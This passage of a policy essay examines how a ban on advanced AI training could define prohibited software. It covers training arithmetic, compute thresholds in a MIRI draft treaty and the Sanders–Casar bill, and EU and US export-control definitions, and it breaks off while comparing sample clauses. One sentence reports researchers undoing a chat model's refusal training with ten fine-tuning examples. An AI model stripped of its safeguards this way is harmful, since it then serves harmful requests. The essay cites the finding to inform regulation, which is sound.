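# Defining prohibited AI software when the frameworks are general numerical tools

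## What AI training software is made of

Engineers produce large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, through a long calculation called training. A training program adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, until a formula that uses them predicts text well. Some legislators and researchers propose a law to halt the most advanced training. Such a law has to state what it forbids, which is difficult because people also use most of the same code to do other work, such as fitting curves to laboratory data, simulating airflow over a wing and pricing financial contracts.

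Two current proposals make this a practical problem. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits AI training above a fixed amount of computation and restricts some research. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. Both chambers' versions are with committees, and people who recklessly breach certain provisions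 could face up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), so a programmer would need to determine from its text whether it covers a given project.

### One training step

Training repeats one short cycle, hundreds of thousands of times for a large model. The cycle starts from arrays, which are tables of numbers. One array holds the data. A language program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Other arrays hold the weights, also called parameters, which training adjusts.

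A neural network is a formula that combines data and weights, mainly by matrix multiplication. To multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers, the program multiplies each entry in a row of the first by the matching entry in a column of the second and adds up the products. It repeats this for every pair of row and column. Between multiplications, the network applies a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without these functions, the chain of multiplications would reduce to a single one, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships.

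Next the program measures the error. A language model's output is a probability for every token that could come next, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 for that token gives an error of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Statisticians use the same measure when they fit a logistic regression to the outcomes of a clinical trial.

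The rest of the cycle is easiest to follow in a model with two weights, small enough to work by hand. Take the formula

prediction = w × x + b,

where x is the input and w and b are the weights. There are two measurements: an input of 1 goes with a value of 3, and an input of 2 goes with a value of 5. Training starts from a guess, here w = 1 and b = 0.

| | Measurement 1 | Measurement 2 | Average |
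|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | 2 | |
| Measured value | 3 | 5 | |
| Prediction | 1 | 2 | |
| Difference (prediction minus measured value) | −2 | −3 | |
| Squared difference | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Derivative with respect to w | −4 | −12 | −8 |
| Derivative with respect to b | −4 | −6 | −5 |

The error measure here is the average squared difference, 6.5. Its derivative with respect to a weight is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. Automatic differentiation computes derivatives exactly, by applying the chain rule of calculus to each operation in the program. In reverse mode, the software records the operations as it performs them: multiply w by x, add b, subtract the measured value, square. It then works backwards through the record from the error. For measurement 2, the derivative of the squaring step is 2 × (−3) = −6. The subtraction and addition leave that number unchanged,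 so the derivative for b is −6. The multiplication by x = 2 doubles it, so the derivative for w is −12.

The optimizer is the rule that turns derivatives into new weights. The simplest one, gradient descent, multiplies each average derivative by a small step size and subtracts the result from the corresponding weight. With a step size of 0.1, w rises from 1 to 1.8 and b from 0 to 0.5. The predictions become 2.3 and 4.1, and the error falls from 6.5 to 0.65. A few hundred more steps bring the weights close to w = 2 and b = 1, where the error is zero. Large training runs commonly use a more elaborate rule such as Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's derivative and of the derivative's square, and uses both to set that weight's step.

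Nothing in this calculation is specific to AI. If x is the concentration of a dye and the measured value is a photometer reading, the table above describes the calibration of a laboratory instrument. A chemist would normally fit a straight line with the textbook least-squares formula, which gives the answer in one step, but most curves have no such formula. To fit the fading of a fluorescent sample, brightness = A × exp(−k × t), the chemist guesses A and k, computes predictions, squares the differences, takes derivatives and updates the two numbers. Specialised update rules such as Levenberg–Marquardt suit small problems like this better than gradient descent, but the order of the steps is the same. A program that already fits the straight line by gradient descent needs only a new formula, new starting guesses and perhaps a new step size to fit the curve.

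Reverse mode makes the method practical for large models. One backward pass computes the derivatives for all the weights, with roughly twice the computation of the forward calculation. A program that nudged each weight separately to see how the error changed would need one forward calculation per weight, or billions for a language model. Other fields also depend on this efficiency. Meteorologists, who call the technique the adjoint method, work backwards through a weather model to find the starting state of the atmosphere that best fits the observations.

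### The layers of the software

Few people who train a model write these operations themselves. Training programs usually rely on several layers of existing software, and some layers contain more AI-specific code than others.

| Layer | Examples | What it does | What in it is specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear algebra library | BLAS, LAPACK, cuBLAS | Multiplies matrices and solves systems of equations | Almost nothing |
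| Language for kernels | CUDA, Triton | Lets programmers write operations for GPUs | Nothing in the language itself, but many of the programs in it |
| Framework | PyTorch, JAX | Combines array arithmetic, automatic differentiation and access to chips | Ready-made parts of neural networks, on top of a general core |
| Library for training across many chips | Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed | Divides one training run among many chips | Much of it, apart from the communication between chips |
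| Training script | nanoGPT | Sets the model, data, error measure and optimizer | The choices it contains |

Linear algebra libraries are the oldest layer. Numerical analysts published the Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms (BLAS) in 1979, and engineers and physicists have relied on them since. cuBLAS is the chip maker Nvidia's version for its GPUs, which carry out thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel. It includes a few options for neural networks, such as applying a function common in language models directly after a multiplication, but physicists can use the library without them.

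A kernel is a small program that runs one operation on a GPU. CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, extends the general-purpose language C++, and programmers in chemistry and fluid dynamics routinely write kernels in it. Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets programmers write kernels in a form close to Python. It was designed for neural networks, but its instructions amount to loading blocks of numbers, doing arithmetic on them and storing the results. Some individual kernels are much more specific and compute only attention, the operation a language model uses to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

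Frameworks such as PyTorch, which originated at Meta, and Google's JAX join these pieces together. The user writes a formula in Python, and the framework runs it on the chip and computes its derivatives. PyTorch also includes complete neural network layers and optimizers. JAX keeps most such parts in separate packages, so its core is closer to a purely general numerical tool. If the ready-made neural network parts were removed from either framework, a programmer could rebuild them from array operations in an afternoon.

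Large models and their training data are too big for one chip to handle, so libraries such as Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed divide the work among many. They can give each chip a different share of the data and then average the derivatives, or split the weights among the chips. Megatron-LM splits the particular matrices of a transformer, the network design behind current language models, and DeepSpeed spreads out the optimizer's running averages. Code like this has little use outside training neural networks. But it relies on general communication operations, such as exchanging and summing arrays, which supercomputer programs have done through the Message Passing Interface, a common standard, since 1994.

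The top layer is the training script, which states which formula to fit to which data. It can be very short. nanoGPT, a public teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each, which are enough to train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. A competent programmer can therefore rewrite this layer more quickly than any other, even though it most clearly identifies a program as AI.

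### Training runs and the count of operations

A training run is a single computation, from start to saved result, that adjusts a model's weights. Scher and colleagues use the term broadly, for "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by derivatives or by another method of search or learning. Pre-training, the first and usually longest run, starts with random weights and uses a very large body of text. Post-training is any further training of the resulting model. It includes fine-tuning, which fits the model to a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Post-training uses largely the same software as pre-training, although reinforcement learning adds a stage that generates and scores the answers.

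Using a finished model, which engineers call inference, means running the formula forwards without changing the weights. Scher and colleagues therefore exclude prompting, or steering a model through the text users give it, from the methods their draft treats as AI development.

The size of a run is usually stated in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: the total number of additions and multiplications. This is a count and says nothing about speed, for which engineers use FLOP per second. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, a simple estimate gives the total:

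training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

The 6 comes from the matrix multiplications. In the forward calculation each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One produces the derivatives for the weights, and the other produces the derivatives that the pass carries back to the layer before. Together they add 4 FLOP. A model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, therefore takes

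6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

The estimate leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which matters more as texts grow longer. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, the estimate should include only those active weights.

Sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips, would need about four months for this run at half their peak speed. Scher and colleagues put that peak at 990 trillion FLOP per second per chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen H100s are about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university lab, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty. The treaty would permit the run only with approval and under monitoring.

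The two-weight fit takes about 20 FLOP per step and a few thousand in total. It uses the same kinds of operations as the Llama run, which is more than 10¹⁹ times larger. Size alone does not identify AI either, since a supercomputer running at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second performs 8.6 × 10²² FLOP in a day, whether it is training a network or simulating the climate.

### Three things a law could define

A legal definition could apply to the code, the trained model or the training run. Code is text that exists before any training begins. Anyone may copy or rewrite it, and most of it has other users. MIRI proposes controlling AI mainly through hardware because, it says, software is hard to monitor.

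Training produces a model, which consists of a file of weights and the formula that uses them. At two bytes per weight, the 7-billion-weight model occupies 14 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. Anyone who has the file can use it without the training software. The Sanders–Casar bill aims its permanent ban at systems of this kind, which it describes by what they can do.

A training run is an event with a location, a duration, an electricity cost and a total number of operations. The draft treaty places its main limits on training runs, and the bill uses the same operation count to determine which systems its temporary pause covers.

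## Test programs and standards for judging a definition

A legal definition needs to be tested, whether it covers the code, the model or the training run. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives six requirements for legal definitions from EU law, US law and good legislative practice. Those requirements are meant for regulation in general, and a prohibition backed by prison terms has to meet two more: people must be able to find out beforehand what it forbids, and programmers must not be able to escape it by rewriting their code. A definition can be tested on eight programs, ranging from a weather forecast to a frontier training run.

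### Schuett's six requirements

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the rule's purpose gives no reason to regulate. It is under-inclusive if it misses cases that the purpose covers, which makes the law less effective. Schuett bases the objection to over-inclusiveness on the principle of proportionality, under which EU measures may go no further than their aims require.

A definition is precise if it is clear whether a particular case falls under it. It is understandable if people without expert knowledge can, at least in principle, apply it. It is practicable if a court or an official can easily decide a case from information they typically have. It is flexible if it can accommodate technical progress.

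A definition can be precise but not practical to apply. "A model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP" has a fairly exact meaning, but an official who has only the weights file cannot tell from it how many tokens the model was trained on, and without that number can only guess the FLOP count.

Schuett concludes that legislators should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set the scope of a law, because existing definitions are highly over-inclusive and vague. One definition he lists, from the US defence act for the 2019 fiscal year, includes any artificial system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". Read literally, this covers the two-weight fit, whose error falls after one pass over two measurements. Nearly the same wording appears in *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft for the US House of Representatives from Rep. Obernolte's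 office. Scher and colleagues adapted a similar definition from a Senate bill and acknowledge that it may be too broad, since they do not want it to cover spellcheckers or image recognition.

Schuett suggests that legislators start from the risks they want to reduce and define the main causes of those risks. He sorts the causes into technical approaches (how developers made the system), applications (what people use it for) and capabilities (what it can do). His table marks "yes" where a kind of definition meets a requirement, and he describes the scoring as subjective.

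| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Every kind of definition is under-inclusive, because risks rarely follow from one property alone. Schuett recommends combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems used by law enforcement and trained on labelled examples. A combination covers fewer harmless systems than any of its elements would alone, but each added element also gives developers another way to avoid the rule.

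The favorable ratings for definitions based on capability come from simple examples, such as whether a machine can move physical objects. Schuett doubts that anyone can define superhuman intelligence precisely enough for a law. He suggests defining abilities that could lead to it, such as a system's ability to repeatedly improve its own performance.

Some legal scholars reply that courts routinely interpret imprecise terms and could define "AI" case by case. Schuett answers that vagueness comes in degrees, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. The scholars' argument is weaker still in criminal law, because the first defendants would go to trial before anyone knew what the term covered.

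### Fair notice

In 1926 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that threatened public contractors with fines and prison if they paid less than the current local daily wage. Employers paid several rates for the same work, and nobody could say where a locality ended. The Court held that a statute violates due process if "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". Judges have since added a second reason for this rule, known as the vagueness doctrine, because a vague criminal law also leaves police and prosecutors free to choose whom to pursue.

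The European counterpart is the principle of legal certainty. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2009 that individuals must be able to "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are". In criminal law, the European Court of Human Rights requires that people be able to foresee which acts are offences, though the answer need not be obvious. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of unlawfully selling medicines complained that French law defined "medicinal product" too loosely. The judges rejected his complaint, partly because people who run a business can take legal advice about its risks.

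A company planning a training run that costs millions can consult a lawyer, but a student who downloads and modifies a model probably doesn't have one. The Sanders–Casar bill would apply to both. Its prison terms cover certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and it forbids acquiring and distributing superintelligence as well as developing it.

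Sanders and Casar's early summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system that equals people at many tasks and beats them at a few would fall under the early wording but not the later one. Under either wording, a developer would need a list of domains and a way of scoring performance in them to know whether a system is covered.

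A definition also has to let developers know before they act whether the act is prohibited. A developer can estimate a training run's computation in advance by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Scher and colleagues therefore limit computation, even though they would prefer to limit capabilities.

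### Resistance to rewriting

A chemist who alters a banned drug to escape the law ends up with a different substance. A programmer can replace every line of a program and still get the same numbers from it. Suppose that a law forbade automatic differentiation. The programmer with the two-weight fit could delete it and write out the derivatives by hand:

for w: 2 × (prediction − measured value) × x

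for b: 2 × (prediction − measured value).

The averages would still be −8 and −5, and training would continue as before.

A definition is under-inclusive if it misses software it should cover on the day the law takes effect. Its resistance to rewriting is how hard it is for developers to change their software afterward so that the definition no longer covers it, measured by the work required and the loss of speed. A definition offers almost no protection if an ordinary programmer can make the change in an afternoon with no loss of speed, but it offers some if the change takes a team of specialists a year or makes training ten times slower.

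Developers could also change the method. Scher and colleagues warn that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence through new kinds of AI that do not technically meet the definition. They therefore define AI broadly, accepting some risk of covering too much in return for a law that is harder to evade.

### Eight programs

Two current proposals set compute thresholds that help place the test programs by size. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which Stan cites. Where developers have not published a count of training operations, a program's dimensions or the peak speed of its chips give an estimate.

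**Weather analysis.** The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts finds the starting state of each forecast by variational data assimilation, which looks for the state x of the atmosphere that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

J(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − b) + ½ Σ (y − H(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − H(x)).

Here b is the previous forecast, y the observations at a given time, and H(x) the readings that the weather model predicts for that time if the atmosphere starts from x. B and R describe the errors that meteorologists expect in the forecast and the observations, and the sum runs over the observation times. The software computes the derivatives of J by the adjoint method (reverse-mode differentiation) and adjusts x step by step. It fits on the order of 10⁸ temperatures, winds and humidities, about as many numbers as the 124 million weights of the smallest GPT-2, and the centre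 fits a new set within hours. One analysis takes at most about 10²⁰ FLOP, based on an hour at a few times 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of the centre's supercomputer.

**Bayesian statistics.** PyMC is a free Python package that estimates unknown quantities and their uncertainty. Its main method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gives the current parameter values a random push, follows the derivatives of their probability for a number of steps, and then accepts or rejects the result. Thousands of repetitions produce a collection of plausible values instead of a single best fit. A textbook example with ten unknowns estimates the effect of coaching for a college admissions test in eight schools. Running four sequences of 2,000 draws, with about ten derivative calculations per draw and a few hundred operations per calculation, takes on the order of 10⁷ FLOP. PyMC computes the derivatives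 automatically and can run its models through JAX.

**Exascale physics.** An exascale computer performs at least 10¹⁸ operations a second. In 2024 a team led by Argonne National Laboratory used Frontier, an exascale computer in Tennessee, to simulate the evolution of the universe with four trillion particles. The program repeatedly calculates the forces on each particle and moves it slightly. It measures no error and has no optimizer, so it learns nothing. It reached a peak of 5.1 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and ran for just over a week. If it sustained that speed, it performed about 3 × 10²³ operations.

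A somewhat longer or faster simulation would pass the draft treaty's number. A machine that sustains 10¹⁸ operations a second reaches 10²⁴ after

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁶ seconds = 11.6 days.

The machine would take 116 days to reach the bill's 10²⁵ operations. Physicists often need 64-bit arithmetic, which shortens the time further under the treaty's counting rule. Scher and colleagues count the higher of two figures, the operations as performed or their equivalent in 16-bit operations. If one 64-bit operation equals four 16-bit ones, in proportion to the number of bits, the machine passes 10²⁴ in 2.9 days. The draft would still not prohibit the physicists' work, because it bans only "training", meaning runs that adjust an AI's parameters. But they would come under inspection, because the draft lists "every supercomputer" among the chip clusters that governments must declare and monitor.

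**A scientific neural network.** GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, predicts the weather ten days ahead. It has 36.7 million weights. Its developers trained it with JAX on about four decades of past weather, which the European centre had reconstructed by variational data assimilation. Training took roughly four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips. Each chip can do at most 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so training took at most 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. Some scientific networks are much larger. ESM3, a 2024 model from EvolutionaryScale that generates protein sequences and structures, has 98 billion weights and took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

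**A small self-contained trainer.** Karpathy's llm.c trains GPT-2 without PyTorch or any other framework. Its simplest version is a single file of about 1,000 lines of C. It contains no automatic differentiation because Karpathy wrote the derivative of each operation by hand. He used the GPU version to train the largest GPT-2 design, with 1.6 billion weights, in 24 hours on one machine with eight H100s, which took about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. His microgpt, from 2026, is some 200 lines of Python that need no additional packages and train 4,192 weights to invent plausible first names. Training it takes around 2 × 10⁸ FLOP, which a laptop processor can perform in less than a second, although plain Python is far slower.

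Megatron-LM is a code library for large-scale training, so it has no weights and uses no FLOP until someone runs it. In 2021 its developers used it on 3,072 Nvidia A100 chips to run training steps for a model with a trillion weights, at 5.02 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that speed, a run would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days.

**A frontier pre-training run.** Companies rarely publish the dimensions of their newest models, so the example is an older one. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 on 15.6 trillion tokens, with up to 16,000 H100s. Its 405 billion weights are all active on every token, which gives

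6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is above the number in both proposals. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls between the two.

**Fine-tuning an open-weight model.** OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120B in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes the model to draft discharge letters, using 10 million tokens of old letters. The model uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights on each token, so the fine-tuning takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about one 16-millionth of the original training compute.

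### What a prohibition means to catch

| | Program | Numbers it fits | FLOP | Intended result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weather analysis | About 10⁸ | At most about 10²⁰ | Spare |
| 2 | PyMC, eight schools | 10 | About 10⁷ | Spare |
| 3 | Cosmology on Frontier | None | Up to about 3 × 10²³ | Spare |
| 4 | GraphCast | 36.7 million | At most 2.1 × 10²² | Spare, but larger relatives are in dispute |
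| 5 | llm.c | 1.6 billion | About 3 × 10²⁰ | Spare |
| 6 | Megatron-LM | None until someone runs it | None until someone runs it | In dispute |
| 7 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Catch |
| 8 | Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B | Up to 117 billion | About 3 × 10¹⁷ | In dispute |

The weather analysis, the statistics package and the cosmology simulation are the easy cases because no one proposes to stop them. Scher and colleagues hope that even the research limits they propose will do negligible damage outside AI.

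Scher and colleagues also mean to leave hobbyists alone, including those who use Karpathy's llm.c. A run of 10²² FLOP would take 16 H100s about a week, and models trained at that scale have so far seemed innocuous to them. That may change, since they cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a run the size of Karpathy's would match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in a little over seven years. They want to restrict research on algorithms, largely to prevent this.

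The draft treaty is meant to preserve narrow, beneficial AI such as GraphCast. It lets the treaty's technical body exempt activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. A protein model like ESM3 would need such an exemption, and supporters could disagree about granting it. Those concerned only about superintelligence would have little reason to refuse, but those who also fear engineered pathogens might.

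Supporters could disagree about Megatron-LM for another reason. Scher and colleagues count strategies for splitting work among chips as one of the "methods used to create frontier models", so one supporter might want to stop people from improving the library. But the draft also permits monitored runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the larger of those need this kind of software, so another supporter could reasonably leave the library alone and control only the runs.

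Fine-tuning is the hardest case to settle. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many are public, and the draft does not try to stop people from using them. It limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP to prevent large modifications. The hospital's job is more than 300,000 times smaller than that limit. Yet small jobs can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used only ten examples to undo much of a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests. A supporter who worries mainly about misuse may therefore want to catch fine-tuning that the treaty would allow. The early summary of the Sanders–Casar bill addressed the problem through the original model, by including any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden capabilities.

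## Defining prohibited software by its technical features

The most direct way to define prohibited software is to list the methods it uses, the operations it performs, and the kind of model it trains. Schuett rates definitions by technical approach as precise and practicable, but also as both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Governments' lists have ranged from a European draft that covered nearly all software to a US export rule so narrow that people in the industry wondered which company it was aimed at.

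### Broad lists

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its definition of an AI system had two parts. Developers had to have used at least one technique from a list, Annex I, and the software had to generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Annex I contained three groups:

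- machine learning, including deep learning and reinforcement learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists
- "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, objected that the proposal's definition of AI covered almost all existing and future software. Any program that computes a mean uses a statistical procedure, so the proposal would classify it as AI. He also objected that the definition missed AI built entirely in hardware, because it began with the word "software".

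The second part of the definition narrows the first very little, since a shop that orders stock based on last year's average sales has made a prediction. The list includes PyMC's method by name, and it covers the weather analysis because that is a form of optimization. Of the five test programs that a prohibition should not cover, only the cosmology simulation clearly falls outside the definition.

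A definition this broad would do more harm in a ban than in the Commission's proposal. The Commission attached most duties only to uses it classed as high-risk, so most programs that met the definition would have faced few obligations or none. A ban with the same definition would forbid all of them.

EU governments removed the statistical group from their version in December 2022, and the final Act of 2024 dropped the list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An introductory paragraph adds that the definition should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Whether a program is covered then depends on what "infers" means. A program that fits a straight line could qualify, because it works out from its data how to make predictions, and nobody wrote the slope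 into it as a rule.

The Commission tried to settle such cases in February 2025 with its *Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, which do not bind the courts. They exclude four kinds of software:

| Excluded kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools that improve mathematical optimization | Linear and logistic regression; machine learning that speeds up part of a physics simulation |
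| Basic data processing | Sorting a database; a dashboard of average sales by region |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that searches ahead by fixed rules |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting a share price as its historical average |

Glauner's mean and the two-weight fit therefore no longer count as AI. But the Commission did not find a technical feature that separates these programs from the rest. It accepts that regression can infer, but excludes it because regression does not go beyond basic data processing. According to the guidelines, one sign that a method is this basic is that people have used it for many years. Age is a poor test for a criminal law, since researchers were already training neural networks by reverse-mode differentiation in the 1980s.

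The guidelines exclude machine learning that approximates cloud physics or turbulence inside a conventional forecast model. The exclusion probably doesn't cover GraphCast, which replaces the whole model with a neural network, although both kinds of program help the same forecasters do the same job. Under the guidelines, llm.c clearly falls within the definition, even though a ban should spare it.

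The United States had tried a list of its own in 2018. A law passed that August requires the Commerce Department to control exports of "emerging and foundational technologies", and in November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public how to identify them. Its notice named 14 fields, and the 11 examples under AI and machine learning were of very different kinds. Neural networks, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning are methods. Computer vision, speech recognition and machine translation are tasks, which programs can perform by many methods. The remaining examples included expert systems, "AI cloud technologies" and "AI chipsets". No entry had a size or performance threshold.

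The bureau received more than 200 comments. Companies and universities objected that the categories were too broad, that they covered consumer products and openly published research, and that foreign competitors already had the same technology. The bureau was only seeking comments at that stage, so the categories did not need to be precise. It never adopted the 11 examples as controls in their original form, and the control it issued 14 months later was far narrower.

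### A list that fits one product

On 6 January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) introduced a licence requirement for exports of one kind of AI software to every country except Canada. The entry's number in the control list is ECCN 0D521. It applies to geospatial imagery software "specially designed", a legal phrase about purpose, for training a deep convolutional neural network to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds automatically. A convolutional network passes small filters across an image to pick out shapes. The software must also have all of these features:

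1. It has a graphical interface in which the user identifies objects, such as vehicles or houses, so that the program can extract samples that show the object and samples that do not.
2. It makes the samples that show the object more alike by standardizing their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains the network to detect the object from both sets of samples.
4. It uses the trained network to find objects in the imagery, by matching the rotational pattern of the samples with that of the objects.

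The conditions are cumulative, and WSGR, a US law firm, advised its clients that software lacking any one of the features is probably outside the control. Unlike the broad lists, this list therefore excludes general frameworks. PyTorch, for example, trains convolutional networks but has no interface for marking vehicles in satellite pictures. None of the eight test programs has one either, so the rule would permit all the harmless programs and also the Llama run.

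The rule is also easy to escape. A developer could delete the graphical interface and have users type the coordinates of each object into a text file, with no effect on the training. Splitting the product into separate programs would be riskier, since WSGR warned that the rule probably covers a company's programs when they work together and jointly meet all the conditions. Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence* told the laboratory's staff that the rule applied to the software but not to the technology, or know-how, needed to develop, produce or use it. An engineer could therefore explain the method to a foreign colleague, who could write the program again.

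The rule was narrow, but the industry complained that it was vague. SPIE, an international society for optics and photonics, pointed out that the bureau had not defined "geospatial imagery", "deep convolutional neural network", "rotational normalization" or "rotational pattern". According to SPIE's *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, the bureau probably had images from satellites and aircraft in mind, but the wording could also cover pictures that cars take of the road to build three-dimensional maps. The terms about rotation could cover certain network designs with built-in handling of rotated images. The law firm Greenberg Traurig thought the control could extend to software for recognizing a broad range of imagery.

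In a technical note, the bureau did define one term, "point cloud", as "a collection of data points defined by a given coordinate system". Taken literally, that definition includes any scatter plot, such as a plot of the two measurements in the two-weight fit.

Trade groups complained that the rule was both too broad and unclear. The Internet Association (2020), which represented large online companies, told the bureau that the rule covered widely available machine learning with no connection to national security. In Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce's Export Control on AI Software Causing Confusion, Industry Says*, Barbara Ryan of the World Geospatial Industry Council said the rule was "so specifically written" that she wondered whom the government wanted to target, and the council's chief executive said that members could not tell whether it applied to them. Both complaints can be valid,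 because each condition a drafter adds excludes some harmless programs but also adds terms that someone has to interpret.

These groups had an interest in a looser rule, and they described what officials might do with the wording, not what officials had done. But their members had reason to care about the doubtful cases, because the government could impose penalties without proving fault. WSGR put the penalty at about $305,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever was greater. The rule also took effect the day it was published, two months before comments were due.

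The bureau could keep software in this temporary category for one year, and could extend that twice if the government also proposed the control to other countries. The government proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls. Because of the pandemic, the group did not formally meet in 2020 and had too little time for the proposal in 2021, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), which extended the control for a third year. The extension repeated the four conditions word for word and still did not define the disputed terms.

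The other states never agreed, and the control lapsed in January 2023. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* page, the United States adopted 46 controls together with other countries under the 2018 law and imposed only this one alone. The entry was still in the published regulations in June 2026, in the Bureau's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, with its expiry date beside it.

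US export rules generally do not apply to software published for anyone to obtain, so PyTorch's public code was exempt however officials read the four conditions. A ban on AI training would lack this exemption, because exempting published code would leave out most of the software people use to train models.

### Three sample clauses

Between the Annex I list and ECCN 0D521, a drafter could choose many levels of detail. Three sample clauses run from broad to narrow:

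- **Clause A:** software that computes derivatives and uses them to update parameters.
- **Clause B:** software that trains neural networks.
- **Clause C:** software that trains transformers across more than 1,000 chips.

| | Program | Intended result | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weather analysis | Spare | Catches | Spares | Spares |
| 2 | PyMC, eight schools | Spare | Catches | Spares | Spares |
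| 3 | Cosmology on Frontier | Spare | Spares, if "parameters" has a narrow meaning | Spares | Spares |
| 4 | GraphCast | Spare, but larger relatives are in dispute | Catches | Catches | Spares |
| 5 | llm.c | Spare | Catches | Catches | Spares on eight chips |
| 6 | Megatron-LM | In dispute | Catches, together with PyTorch | Catches | Catches |
| 7 | Llama 3.1 405B | Catch | Catches | Catches | Catches |
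| 8 | Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B | In dispute | Catches | Catches | Spares |

**Clause A** describes the calculation that the Llama run shares with the analysis of a fading fluorescent sample. It would cover PyTorch, JAX and four of the five programs that a ban should spare. The fifth, the cosmology simulation, falls outside the clause only if a court reads "parameters" narrowly. The simulation updates each particle's position using the force on it, which is the negative derivative of the particle's gravitational energy with respect to that position. If the clause used "stored numbers" instead of "parameters", it would cover most of computational physics.

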